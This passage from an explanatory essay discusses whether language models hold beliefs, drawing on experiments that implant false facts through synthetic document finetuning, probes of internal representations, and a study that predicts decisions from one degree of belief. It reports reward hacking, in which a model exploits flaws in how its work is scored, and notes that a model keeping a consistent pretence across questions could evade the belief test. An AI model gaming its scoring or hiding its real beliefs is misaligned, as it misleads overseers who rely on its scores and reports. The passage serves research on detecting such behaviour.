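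Researchers tested whether the models used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A model that believes cakes need hotter ovens should expect the ovens to wear out sooner. Models trained on documents and models that had only received instructions passed most of these tests, but the edited models did poorly.

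The researchers then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had another AI system argue against the false fact for four turns of conversation. The models that had only received instructions often gave in. Those trained on documents usually kept their belief, and some tried to persuade the other system. Asking one of the document-trained models to think for longer made almost no difference.

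*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training a model on documents so that it would adopt whatever facts its instructions contained. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but under repeated challenge the model still abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs implanted directly by training on documents.

An interpreter who wanted the cake model to be right could decide that it was only pretending. Slocum and colleagues also tested this possibility by training a model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend that a false claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the claim as true. The cake model kept setting ovens to 450°F without any such instructions, so the simplest explanation is that it had a false belief, or at least something that functions like one.

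Lewis's standard seems to suit the case better, since a reader with 40,000 documents in favour of 450°F would have good reason to believe it. But the researchers also put notices at the top of the documents saying that they were false, including one that called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The models could recognise these warnings when asked, yet training on the documents still implanted all but the most absurd facts. Those beliefs are hard to call reasonable, and few people who imagined themselves reading such documents would have predicted them. Henderson's advice to rely on research about a subject's actual errors works better here than assuming that the subject's beliefs are true or like ours.

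Testing for coherence is useful even when a model only partly holds a belief. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as the mistake when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was false. There may be no simple answer to whether it believed the law. The case for a belief would have been much stronger if the model had relied on the law in both situations.

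The evidence from inside the models is less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false. So a method that starts from a model's accurate beliefs can also detect false ones, as Herrmann and Levinstein hoped. But the probes gave much the same result for models that had only received instructions, even though those models often dropped the claim when challenged. The probes may therefore detect what a model is treating as true for the moment, as a barrister can treat her client as innocent without believing it.

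In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes to separate truths from falsehoods, including the implanted ones. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods they hadn't been trained on, but not the most plausible ones. The invented documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of that, so the result doesn't prove that the model secretly disbelieved the falsehoods the probes identified.

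Even a successfully implanted belief may not have the effects people want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted these tests for beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how people mark its work. Training that rewards this can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Synthetic document finetuning didn't prevent this wider misbehavior, so researchers can't assume that changing what a model says it believes will change what it learns from later training.

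### One belief and sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested coherence and use together by asking whether a single number, a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They did not look inside the models.

The researchers chose three questions: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each question, they gave nine models 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. In three of the prompts they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against the player.

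Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, the choice was whether to take a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. If the gain or cost ratio is r, saying yes gives the best average result when the probability is at least 1/(r + 1), which is 20% when r is 4.

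Smolin and Wilder supposed that the model had a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that its chance of saying yes depended on z in this way:

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z, with β greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The values of α and β for each prompt come from the model's behaviour in other cases. Together they fix the threshold, which is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. A larger β makes the shift from no to yes around the threshold sharper. For example, suppose the threshold is 20%. If β is 3, a model with a degree of belief of 10% will say yes about 8% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 30% will say yes about 83% of the time. If β is 0.5, these figures are 40% and 57%, so knowing the model's degree of belief hardly helps to predict its answer.

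The researchers inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was much lower for weaker models. The researchers could also predict the strong models' behaviour fairly well on a subject or wording they hadn't used to fit the equation. Allowing the models two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

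Weaker models also needed different degrees of belief to say yes to different versions of the same problem. They were often more reluctant to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of them, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers, so asking a capable model how likely something is can be a good way to measure its belief.

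This method doesn't require the beliefs to be true. A model that is wrong about who the werewolf is can still be easy to predict, as long as it votes and bets according to its belief. The results are therefore good evidence that an interpreter can attribute useful degrees of belief by looking for rational coherence, without first deciding what is true.

The method needs an assumption to exclude backwards interpretations. If we replace z with 1 − z and make β negative, the equation predicts the same decisions. As with the mud drinker, an opposite belief combined with an opposite desire explains the same behaviour. Smolin and Wilder exclude such interpretations by requiring β to be positive and by assuming that the probabilities a model reports match its beliefs on average. If a model lied about the probability but acted on its real belief, its answers would be inconsistent and the method would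 probably expose it. But a model that kept up the same pretence in all 16 answers would fit the equation well, and so would one that answered every question as a particular person would.

Smolin and Wilder checked for one kind of hidden knowledge by testing whether a model's decisions carried information about the right answer beyond what the inferred belief contained. They found very little for capable models. But this check can't detect knowledge that never affects a model's decisions. The decisions were also single answers to hypothetical questions, with no real patient and no stakes for the model. Smolin and Wilder say that others still need to test whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in longer tasks.

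Their last experiment tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced, which gives some support to Chalmers's decision to tie quasi-beliefs to conversations. Answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, so the model's training seems to supply part of the belief. But if a model's reasoning has led it to suspect that Jamie is a werewolf, an interpreter who wants to know how it will vote should ask in the same conversation.
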